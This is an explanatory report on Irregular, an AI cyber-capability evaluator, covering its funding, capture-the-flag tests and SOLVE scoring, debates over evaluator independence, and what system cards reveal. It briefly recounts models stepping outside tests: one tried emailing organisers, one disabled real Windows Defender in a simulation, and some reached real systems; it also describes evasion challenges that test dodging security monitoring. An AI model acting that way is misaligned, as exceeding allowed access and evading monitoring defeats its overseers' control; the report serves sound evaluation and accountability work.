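# Irregular as a third-party AI evaluator: reception, independence and criticism

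## What Irregular does and how it became the leading labs' cyber tester

Irregular is an Israeli company that AI developers pay to find out what their models can do in a cyberattack. Dan Lahav, its chief executive, and Omer Nevo, its chief technology officer, founded it in 2023 as Pattern Labs and changed the name in September 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all used its tests on their models. Irregular is a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety claims. This report calls the developers that hire Irregular its client labs.

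Several other evaluators work with the same developers. METR, a nonprofit, measures how much AI systems can do on their own and reviews developers' risk reports. Apollo Research is best known for testing models for deception and scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate). The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack skills. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models for national security risks under agreements with developers. Irregular has a narrower focus than most of these evaluators, specializing mainly in hacking.

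### Founders, money and offices

Lahav and Nevo met through competitive debating, according to Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. Nevo is a world champion debater, and Lahav has the highest individual ranking in the history of the world championship. Lahav had worked as an AI researcher at IBM, and Nevo had run projects at Google Research, including one on detecting wildfires.

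The company did its early work in stealth. On 17 September 2025, Irregular (2025) announced in a press release that it had raised $80 million in funding led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Swish Ventures also invested, as did Assaf Rappaport and Ofir Ehrlich, the chief executives of the Israeli-founded technology companies Wiz and Eon. Calcalist described two rounds a few weeks apart, $30 million from Sequoia and then about $50 million from the wider group. TechCrunch's *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (Brandom, 2025) put the valuation at $450 million, citing one unnamed source close to the deal.

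Irregular described its annual revenue only as "millions", according to Kovacs in *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*. It had 25 employees at the time and 50 a year later, when Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported that it was negotiating a new funding round led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital. The round was still open on 23 September 2026, and the company did not answer the newspaper's questions about it.

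Irregular may have had an earlier backer, Good Ventures, which belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a major donor to AI safety causes. Effort's *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026), an article openly hostile to Irregular, names Good Ventures as the first investor. Calcalist and the press release don't mention it, but they cover only the 2025 funding.

Most of Irregular's staff work in Israel, and its presence in the United States is less clear. Effort identifies two linked legal entities, a Delaware corporation and an Israeli company registered in Tel Aviv, and the 2025 press release has a San Francisco dateline, but neither shows that the company has a working US office. Built In's *Irregular*, a profile on a recruitment site, lists only an Israeli location, with every open job in Tel Aviv.

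### How a test runs

A client lab gives Irregular access to a model, often before its public release. The lab may first switch off the model's misuse filters, because refusals can hide the model's ability to carry out attacks. This is called reduced-safeguard testing, and it is meant to measure the most a model can do. Irregular doesn't specify in its general description of its platform which tests it runs this way.

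Irregular then picks or builds the challenges, which it sorts into three main types. In vulnerability challenges, the model must find and exploit a weakness in software. In evasion challenges, it must complete a task without setting off security monitoring. In network attack simulations, it must work through a set of simulated devices towards an objective, deciding for itself what to try next. The company writes most of its challenges in-house because public challenges and their solutions may be in a model's training data.

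Many of the tests are capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), a format from hacking competitions. Irregular hides a "flag", usually a long random string, somewhere in the test environment, which consists of the target's computers and simulated network. The model receives a goal, some details of the environment and instructions for its tools, such as a command line. It then has a limited number of interactions to find the flag. The run counts as a success if the string appears anywhere in the model's commands, their output or the model's own text.

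With a flag, there is little dispute about what counts as success. Models often mention the right technique and then drop it for something else, and without a flag a human grader would have to decide how much credit that deserves. Because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, evaluators repeat a challenge and measure how often the model succeeds.

Irregular also tells the client how the model failed. OpenAI hired Irregular to test GPT-5 before its 2025 release, and Irregular reported that the model sometimes identified the correct path but did not take it, either because it judged the path unlikely to work or because it pursued a simpler idea that did not work. Irregular concluded that GPT-5 was an improvement on earlier models but not a dependable offensive tool. The lab decides whether to release a model and with what protections, and it can use findings like these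 to do so. It may also publish some of them in the system card, the document released with a model to report its capabilities, risks and test results.

Models do not always stay inside the exercise. In late 2025, on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Securing the AI Frontier*, Lahav described a model that recognised it was in a CTF, apparently found the challenge too hard, and tried to email the organisers for help. It failed because it had made up the address. Lahav told this as a funny story with a serious point for businesses, but it seems more serious now that developers have disclosed, in the summer of 2026, that their models reached real systems during Irregular's tests.

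Single challenges have also become too easy. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reported that recent models had mostly exhausted the company's existing tasks, including ones it rated hard, and introduced a suite of longer scenarios in which a model must chain many tasks into one operation. No model Irregular had tried could solve the suite at that point, but the company has since acknowledged that models can chain tasks into full operations.

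### Scoring difficulty with SOLVE

Irregular uses SOLVE, short for "Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits", to rate how hard a challenge is, since a success rate means little without that information. *Introducing SOLVE* describes the aim as being able to state that an AI consistently solves challenges at level 3, struggles at level 5 and cannot do level 7. Competition organisers usually gauge difficulty with labels such as "easy" or "hard", which are difficult to compare between competitions, or by how many teams succeed, which requires running a competition for every new challenge.

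With SOLVE, someone who already knows the solution to a challenge answers a fixed set of questions about how hard it is to read and analyse the code, to find the weakness and to build a working attack on it, and how much specialist knowledge all this requires. Each of these four components gets a score from 0 to 10. A formula combines them into a total close to the highest component score, on the reasoning that a challenge with one very hard stage is hard even if the rest is trivial. A total below 4 is easy, within reach of a newcomer to security research. Medium runs from 4 to 6.9, hard from 7 to 8.9, and expert from 9 up.

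Irregular checked the scores against 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition with 2,073 registered teams. The measure was R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to another accounts for:

| What Irregular compared with the SOLVE score | R² |
| --- | --- |
| Number of teams that solved the challenge (log scale) | 0.83 |
| Difficulty label from the challenge's authors | 0.79 |
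| Time until the first team solved it (log scale) | 0.72 |

The correlation between the number of solving teams and the first solve time is only 0.88, so SOLVE had little room to do better. This is decent evidence that SOLVE tracks difficulty for people, but the sample is small, and Irregular chose the challenges and assigned the scores itself. Irregular acknowledges that the criteria are subjective, that two experts may score the same challenge differently, and that what is hard for a human may not be hard for a model.

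This version of SOLVE is also limited to finding and exploiting weaknesses in code that the solver can inspect. It excludes network attack simulations and has no component for staying hidden. Yet Irregular used SOLVE's intervals to sort its whole cyber challenge set into difficulty levels, including the evasion and network challenges.

The company later filled much of that gap with an extension, and Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* contains a full worked example. SOLVE+ keeps the scores for finding weaknesses and exploiting them, and adds reconnaissance, operational security (staying hidden), social engineering and planning. The author of a scenario divides it into steps and scores each step on every capability except planning. The scores within a step combine like this, where n is the number of capabilities and c stands for each one's score:

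step score = ln( e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1) )

Using exponentials gives the hardest capability the most weight. Subtracting n − 1 means that a capability the step does not need, which is scored 0, adds nothing. A step with 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security scores 3.2, while a step with two capabilities at 3.0 scores 3.7. The same formula then combines the step scores into a scenario score, to which one-fifth of the planning score is added.

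Irregular's example is a ten-step exercise that the American nonprofit MITRE built from the known methods of APT29, a hacking group that many attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attacker gets into one machine, takes the data within reach, sets up longer-term access and moves to a second machine. Moving to the second machine is the hardest step, with a score of 3.4. Collecting and removing data from the first machine scores 3.0, and a later round of collection only 0.8. Planning scores 4.2, which adds 0.84 to the total of 5.4. The ten steps together account for the remainder, roughly 4.6.

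So every step is easy on Irregular's scale, but the operation as a whole is medium. That seems right for hacking, where much of the work is keeping a long plan coherent. The size of the effect depends on the one-fifth weight for planning, which Irregular calls its "current best estimate". The total can also change with how finely the author divides the operation into steps, since two steps scored 3.0 each give a total of 3.7. Irregular treats the total as coarse and reports the step-by-step scores next to it.

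### What else the firm sells, and to whom

A valuation of $450 million is high for a business with revenue in the millions and a handful of large clients. Investors were probably paying for the strategy Lahav described on Sequoia Capital's podcast. The labs meet new security problems first, so Irregular works with them to anticipate problems up to two years ahead. It wants to have defences ready to sell to ordinary businesses by the time they hand serious work to AI agents.

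Some of that defensive work uses the same simulations as the tests. Irregular records what happens inside the model and around it during an attack, uses the data to train detectors, and adds or removes a defence to see whether it changes the result. In one simulation, a model working as a company's file assistant disabled the real Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. Lahav stressed that this was a toy setup.

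The firm also does research and advisory work. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* lists a white paper with Anthropic on confidential inference, which uses specialised hardware protections to guard a model's weights and its users' data while the model runs, and a paper with the research organisation RAND on preventing the theft of model weights. Lahav has described work on security standards for data centres, and Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* also mentions compliance standards and security roadmaps for customers. In September 2026 Nevo told the newspaper Globes, in *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*, that Irregular also strengthens models' defensive capabilities and helps train them to be safer. The firm therefore helps to improve some of the products it tests, which matters for its independence.

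Accounts of when each client signed up do not quite match. In an answer about the past year, Nevo told Globes that Google and OpenAI had "become our clients". But the founders had told Calcalist in September 2025 that they already had revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Information also reported, in a profile of Lahav when the company was two years old, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all hired Irregular. Perhaps Nevo meant larger contracts.

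### Reputation before August 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the public record on Irregular was short and almost entirely favourable, and much of it came from Irregular or its investors. Sequoia called the firm "an indispensable partner in the race toward AGI" in the post announcing its investment. Trade coverage of the funding relied heavily on the press release, and SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025) repeats the release's list of achievements nearly word for word.

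One item on that list shows how little the list was checked. Irregular's website says that the system cards for three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, cite its evaluations. The press release has "GPT-4 o3, o4 mini and GPT-5", which looks like a typo. Sequoia Capital's post and SiliconANGLE's article put a comma after "GPT-4", which turns it into a fourth model whose system card cites Irregular. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the year Pattern Labs began.

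The claim about OpenAI is otherwise the easiest to check, because Irregular cites pages 31 to 34 of the GPT-5 system card. The claim about Google DeepMind is vaguer. Irregular says on its website that DeepMind researchers both cited the company and used its platform in a paper on AI cyberattack capabilities, but the press release mentions only the citation.

The evidence that SOLVE is widely used is weaker. According to Irregular's press release, the UK government and Anthropic both use the framework, and Anthropic used it to vet cyber risks in Claude 4. Sequoia and SiliconANGLE repeat this, but all three accounts come from Irregular, which has an interest in the claim. In its later SOLVE+ article, Irregular wrote that "leading frontier AI labs" had used SOLVE for 18 months, but it named none of them.

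The British connection has the same problem. Irregular calls itself a "partner" of the UK government in vetting models' cyber capabilities, a host on Sequoia Capital's podcast called the government a customer, and Calcalist listed it among the clients without quoting any British official. None of these accounts names a department or a contract, or makes clear whether British officials ran their own tests with SOLVE or bought tests from Irregular. There is good evidence that the leading labs paid for the firm's work, both from The Information's reporting and from the founders. But before August 2026, the evidence of how much weight the labs or the British government gave to its scores came mostly from Irregular itself.

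## Can an evaluator paid by the developer be independent?

Irregular's client labs pay it to test their own models, so it clearly isn't independent of them in every sense. But hardly any evaluator is. A nonprofit like METR can live on donations and still see only what a developer agrees to show it. It helps to ask five questions separately:

- Who pays for the work?
- Who chooses the tests?
- Who may publish the results?
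- How much can the evaluator see?
- What other links do the two sides have?

The comparison below draws mainly on OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) for Irregular, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) for METR, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) for Apollo, and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* for the two government institutes. "Unclear" marks points that these sources don't resolve.

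| | Irregular | METR | Apollo Research | UK AISI | CAISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | Client labs, plus venture investors | Donors; free tokens but no fee from Anthropic | Unclear for its OpenAI pilot | UK government | US government |
| Who chooses the tests | Irregular writes most challenges; who sets the scope is unclear | METR, within a scope agreed with the developer | Apollo, within four agreed areas | Unclear | Unclear |
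| Who may publish | Irregular, after OpenAI's approval; unclear for other labs | METR, after redactions that it can disclose | Apollo, after redactions that it can explain | Unclear | Unclear |
| Access | Early models, with and without safeguards | Six staff inside Anthropic; narrower access at OpenAI | Six staff inside OpenAI for four months | Testing by agreement with developers | Testing by agreement with developers |
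| Other links | Sells defences and advice; helps train models | Social ties to lab staff; shared offices | Joint research with OpenAI; offers a monitoring product | Helps OpenAI improve safeguards; others unclear | Helps OpenAI improve safeguards; others unclear |

No evaluator does well on every row. The government institutes are the most financially independent, but they need a developer's agreement to test an unreleased model. Irregular does worst on money and business links.

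### Second party or third party?

Researchers disagree about whether a government institute counts as a third party. In *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) called UK AISI a "second party", along with the network of outside experts that OpenAI recruits to probe its models. Longpre used "third party" for a much wider group of users, journalists, researchers and well-meaning hackers who report flaws in AI systems, and argued that this group offers the most independence.

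*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) treats the same institutes as third parties. It cites pre-release tests by UK AISI and CAISI as evidence that outside assessment works, because developers fixed problems the institutes found. OpenAI also treats them as third parties in its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, listing them under their earlier names with METR and Apollo Research.

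The disagreement is mostly about which kind of independence matters. A government institute looks like a third party because it doesn't need the developer's money, but it also looks like a second party because it needs the developer's permission to see a model early. If needing permission makes an evaluator a second party, then METR, Apollo and Irregular are probably second parties too whenever they examine an unreleased model. But that would group together evaluators in very different positions. If a developer shut out UK AISI, the institute would keep its budget, whereas Irregular would lose a paying client.

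### The conflict-of-interest argument

The case against relying on a paid tester runs roughly like this:

1. The developer picks the tester and pays it.
2. The developer can decline to hire it again.
3. The developer controls what the tester publishes.
4. Few other companies could hire the tester instead.

So the tester is under pressure to produce results the developer likes. The results may still be accurate, since a tester can report honestly under pressure.

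Irregular is a tester that the developer picks and pays. OpenAI says that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, that some decline it, and that no payment depends on the result. This policy rules out a bonus for favorable results, but an evaluator that wants another contract still has an incentive to please the developer.

The best reply to the concern about rehiring is that nonprofits face the same threat. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't seriously check Anthropic, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that accountants with ties like these would probably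 have to withdraw from an audit.

Yet METR has criticised Anthropic in public and kept its access. In March 2026, METR found several weak claims in Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developer or users. In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report, on the risks of AI automating research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Anthropic widened METR's access in October. In November, METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

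This is decent evidence that a developer will tolerate criticism. But in all three reviews METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low, so the reviews don't show how Anthropic would react to an evaluator that thought a model too dangerous to use. METR is also in a better position than Irregular to risk criticizing Anthropic. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. If Anthropic stopped working with them, both would lose access, but Irregular would also lose income.

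The premise about publication has the most direct evidence. OpenAI has released excerpts from its contracts with pre-release testers. Under these terms, a tester may publish its work only for non-commercial purposes and only after OpenAI approves the text in writing. The tester's work product and the contract terms count as confidential information. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so Irregular's contract may differ, but OpenAI lists Irregular's GPT-5 assessment among the reports it reviewed before publication. OpenAI says it reviews such reports for confidentiality and accuracy.

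METR accepts redactions too, but it has negotiated the right to tell readers about them. It discloses at the start of its November assessment of Anthropic that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sato, answering for METR on the forum LessWrong, listed what was missing from its GPT-5 report, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of the cuts affected the conclusions. The contract excerpts from OpenAI include no such right for the tester, and without it readers can't tell whether a report has been cut.

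The premise about scarce clients is weaker. At least four competing developers have used Irregular's tests, so losing one wouldn't end the business. Its 2025 funding also far exceeded its revenue, so it could probably afford to give up a contract. But its valuation probably depends on being the tester that all the leading labs use, and a public falling-out with one would damage that position.

Reputation also gives some protection. UK AISI tests for the same skills, so a wildly lenient result from Irregular might stand out. The labs also need accurate results for their own decisions, because a model that hacks better than they expected creates problems for them too. But the protection from reputation is limited by how much of a tester's work people can check. If only the client sees the full results, the tester mainly has to keep its reputation with the client.

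There is no documented case of payment altering an Irregular result, and even Effort, which is hostile to the company, doesn't allege one. This is only modest reassurance, because confidentiality terms like OpenAI's would make such a case hard to discover.

### Which way the bias might run

The argument so far assumes that developers want reassuring results, and they often do, particularly just before a release. But Irregular also sells defences, and alarming results help to sell them.

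Sequoia Capital, an investor in Irregular, says that at an early meeting Lahav predicted AI would soon get past the security software on ordinary computers by itself, then showed an example of an agent doing it in a test environment. Sequoia presents this as proof of foresight. The test result was also frightening, which probably helped persuade Sequoia to invest.

Apollo Research has a similar incentive, since it promotes a monitoring product called Watcher on the same website where it publishes its research on scheming. A developer can also gain from a frightening result if it makes the model look powerful. Effort accuses Irregular and Anthropic of using sensational language about rogue AI to distract from their own mistakes.

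These pressures don't necessarily cancel out, because Irregular might be tempted to go easy on a client in a pre-release report and to overstate risks in its own articles and sales pitches. Its verdict on GPT-5 was neither very alarming nor very flattering, but one example can't show the direction of any bias.

### The founders' philanthropic ties

Effort's September 2026 article also describes a different kind of tie. It calls Irregular an "Effective Altruist firm", after effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has funded much of AI safety. Its factual claims are specific:

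- Omer Nevo sits on the boards of Effective Altruism Israel and two related nonprofits, Heron and Probably Good.
- Nevo and his brother Sella co-founded Probably Good, as well as an organisation that teaches people about effective altruism.
- Dan Lahav received $395,000 to start a course with Sella Nevo.
- Coefficient Giving, Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropic organisation (formerly Open Philanthropy), funds all three nonprofits.
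- Moskovitz's Good Ventures was Irregular's first investor.

The claims about the grants and the early investment come from Effort's account, and confirming them would require the donors' grant records and Irregular's share register. The article is also not fully consistent about the funding. Its text describes all of these ventures as funded by Moskovitz, but its diagram connects Lahav to a different donor, the EA Infrastructure Fund. The diagram also shows Coefficient Giving funding Heron and Probably Good, but has no such link to Effective Altruism Israel.

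Effort also makes the much bigger claims that Irregular is "inseparable" from these foundations and that Irregular and Anthropic have used paid influencers to shift the blame for the 2026 incidents. Board seats and grants don't establish either claim. Even if all the listed ties are real, they show only that the founders belong to a movement worried about AI, and perhaps that one of the movement's main donors owned part of the company. The important link for Irregular's independence from a client lab would be between those donors and the lab. Effort calls some of the foundations "Anthropic-connected", but its diagram of documented relationships doesn't include Anthropic.

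The ties are still worth disclosing to readers of a tester's results, because an investor who cares about AI risk may want the tester to find danger. But this would bias the tester towards alarm, so it is a poor explanation for a tester going easy on its clients.

### What outside evaluators got in late 2026

The argument over independence became more practical in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Such evaluators, known as embedded assessors, have continuing access inside a developer under an agreed scope.

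Apollo Research had been arguing for this kind of access. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model comes too late to catch dangers that arise while the developer is still training it or using it internally. Some risks also depend more on the company's procedures than on the model. A hacking test of a nearly finished model, like many of Irregular's, can't cover these risks.

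Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members use company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but its evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

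According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's first assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, and included about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data. METR took no payment, only free tokens (credit for running Anthropic's models). It had a lot of access by the standards of the field, but its team was small for a company of Anthropic's size.

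Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Irregular earns revenue from Anthropic, but outsiders don't know how much, so they can't judge whether it would meet that standard.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. In September it published principles under which, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported, labs would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

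- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their own training or oversight.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and sets its own priorities within that run. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.)
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a six-week pilot reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.
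- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, is helping OpenAI to monitor and debug training.

Irregular is not among the four, and the announcement doesn't give a reason.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. It can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The full version of its report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

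Apollo has another restriction: it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought that it fell short of Altman's promise and that Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the company.

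Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to speak to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

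These agreements leave much of the control with the developer, but METR, Apollo and Transluce have told the public what they may examine and what they may not publish. Sequoia Capital wrote in 2025 that Irregular was "embedding directly" with AI labs, which sounds similar, but Irregular has not made the same disclosures.

### Standards, audits and licences

Some remedies only require evaluators to disclose more. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for minimum operating conditions. OpenAI has proposed that outside evaluators report which system they tested, what tools and resources they had, how they tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how they checked the results. Irregular could adopt both without changing who pays it.

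Brundage and colleagues want to go further and build a profession of AI auditors, which could include for-profit firms. They would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and would impose waiting periods on people who move between auditing and industry. Standard terms of engagement would stop developers from choosing auditors for their leniency. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain work from such a system.

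Their proposal also distinguishes an audit from a test. An audit in their sense covers the whole organisation, including its security and how it makes decisions. Irregular's hacking tests could be evidence in such an audit but wouldn't amount to one. They define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At the highest level, which isn't yet feasible, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

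California's governor signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits, The Star reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A developer covered by the Illinois law can't skip the next year's audit after an unfavorable one, but the audit requirement alone doesn't stop it from hiring a lenient auditor.

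A licence could help with that, because someone other than the client would decide who is fit to do the work. Licensing became part of a dispute in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web reported in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026) that evaluators would need no licence under the bill, and that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic agreed to rewrite wording that would have overridden some state laws.

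The case against licensing evaluators now is reasonable. The field has few experienced evaluators, and a slow or badly designed licence could keep new ones out, leaving developers reliant on the same few firms. But without a licence or some other outside check, the developer still decides whether its tester is good enough.

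## What system cards reveal about Irregular's tests, and what they leave out

Outsiders could spot a lenient tester more easily if they could check its work, but for Irregular they mostly have to rely on documents from the labs. Irregular reports its results to the client lab, which decides what to print in the model's system card. Irregular also publishes articles about some of its tests, but these can be less detailed than the card. Its article on GPT-5 refers readers to OpenAI's system card "for a deeper dive".

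### The o3 and o4-mini results

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini includes a section on tests by Pattern Labs, Irregular's name at the time. The models attempted 36 challenges in the firm's three usual categories.

| | o3 | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion, average success rate | 51% | 51% |
| Network attack simulation, average success rate | 29% | 25% |
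| Vulnerability discovery and exploitation, average success rate | 29% | 34% |
| Easy challenges solved | 16 of 19 | 14 of 19 |
| Medium challenges solved | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Hard challenges solved | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Pattern Labs concluded that o3 "would provide only limited assistance to a moderately skilled cyberoffensive operator". One reason was that the model sometimes mistook a small setback for a serious failure and changed its whole strategy. The card has no matching conclusion for o4-mini, although both models solved 23 challenges. OpenAI wrote that o3 had improved on the earlier o3-mini but didn't give o3-mini's scores.

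OpenAI doesn't define "solved", but it probably means that at least one attempt succeeded. Each model solved 64% of the challenges, yet neither had an average success rate above 51% in any category, so both must have failed on some attempts at challenges they eventually solved. Without the number of attempts, a reader can't tell whether o3 typically needed two tries or fifty to solve a challenge.

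The results for hard challenges are weaker evidence than they appear because there were only four such challenges. A model with a 30% chance of solving each one would still fail all four about a quarter of the time. The card doesn't include error ranges that would show this uncertainty.

It's also unclear who wrote the section. In the same card, OpenAI links to METR's full report on the two models and labels its own text as a summary. It does neither for Pattern Labs, so readers can't tell which sentences came from the tester or what OpenAI left out.

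### The GPT-6 Astra results

Irregular still had its own section in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026). By then Irregular was using three sets of tests. In FrontierCyber, the model attacks current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench consists of long, multi-stage operations, and the Atomic Challenges are shorter tasks in the three older categories.

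Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers the same tests, and the two accounts are more useful together. Both compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Who published it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | Both |
| FrontierCyber, success on easy challenges | 14% | 63% | Irregular |
| FrontierCyber, success on medium challenges | 15% | 30% | Irregular |
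| FrontierCyber, success on hard challenges | 17% | 39% | Irregular |
| FrontierCyber, elite challenges solved | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | Both, but only OpenAI gave the number of challenges |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Both, but only OpenAI gave Sol's score |
| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | 27% | 59% | Both |
| Atomic, vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% | Both, but only Irregular gave Sol's score |
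| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% | Both, but only Irregular gave Sol's score |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% | Both, but only Irregular gave Sol's score |

The FrontierCyber result is the strongest evidence of improvement, because a gap of 52 challenges out of 226 is too large to be luck. But if Irregular gave Astra more attempts, that could explain part of the gap, and neither account includes the number of attempts.

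Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Irregular says it grouped the challenges by "predicted difficulty", but its predictions don't seem to match how difficult the challenges were for these models. OpenAI's card includes only the total and the elite result, so its readers can't see this pattern.

OpenAI's system card lists browsers among the products in which Astra found and exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to the products' makers). It leaves out Irregular's explanation that it had switched off a layer of the browser's protection for the test, so the attack it describes would not fully compromise a browser in ordinary use. The card's section on Irregular also leaves out the evaluator's conclusion that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems".

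OpenAI does not appear to have been trying to make Astra seem safe. It rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework, partly because its own staff had seen Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI also published a less alarming finding from Irregular, which saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

### Which omissions does secrecy justify?

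There are two good reasons to keep some details of hacking tests private. One is that published tasks can leak into training data, and the Astra card gives an example. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from known browser flaws, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

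The other reason is that details can help attackers. This matters more for FrontierCyber than for tests with invented targets, because Astra found flaws in products that people use. Irregular says it is reporting them to the affected parties and withholding technical details in the meantime.

These reasons don't cover most of what is missing from the two accounts of Astra:

| What readers can't find | Could it spoil the test for later models? | Could it help attackers? |
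| --- | --- | --- |
| The full tasks and their solutions | Yes | Yes |
| Number of attempts per challenge | No | No |
| Tools, time and computing budget | Hardly | Slightly, if very detailed |
| Version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on | No | No |
| Error ranges | No | No |
| Payment and contract terms | No | No |
| Who wrote and edited the summary | No | No |

Labs already publish many of these details for other tests. In the Astra card, OpenAI explains that each ExploitBench score combines five attempts, and it describes the files and tools the model received. In the section on SecureBio, which tested Astra's biology skills, OpenAI specifies which versions of the model SecureBio used and states that the production safeguard classifiers were off for the capability tests. The section on Irregular contains none of this information.

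That makes the omission hard to defend, especially since the reporting falls short of what OpenAI itself has proposed outside evaluators should report. If Irregular tested a version of Astra that refused some tasks, for instance, the scores could understate what the model can do.

A company may have ordinary commercial reasons to keep the prices in its contracts private. But a lab could disclose that it paid for a test, and whether it had the right to edit the summary, without revealing the price.

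### Anthropic's card and METR's reviews

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, covers a single model with two different sets of safeguards. Its cyber section includes results from four benchmarks and names three organisations that attacked the model's safeguards: Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan. It doesn't name Irregular.

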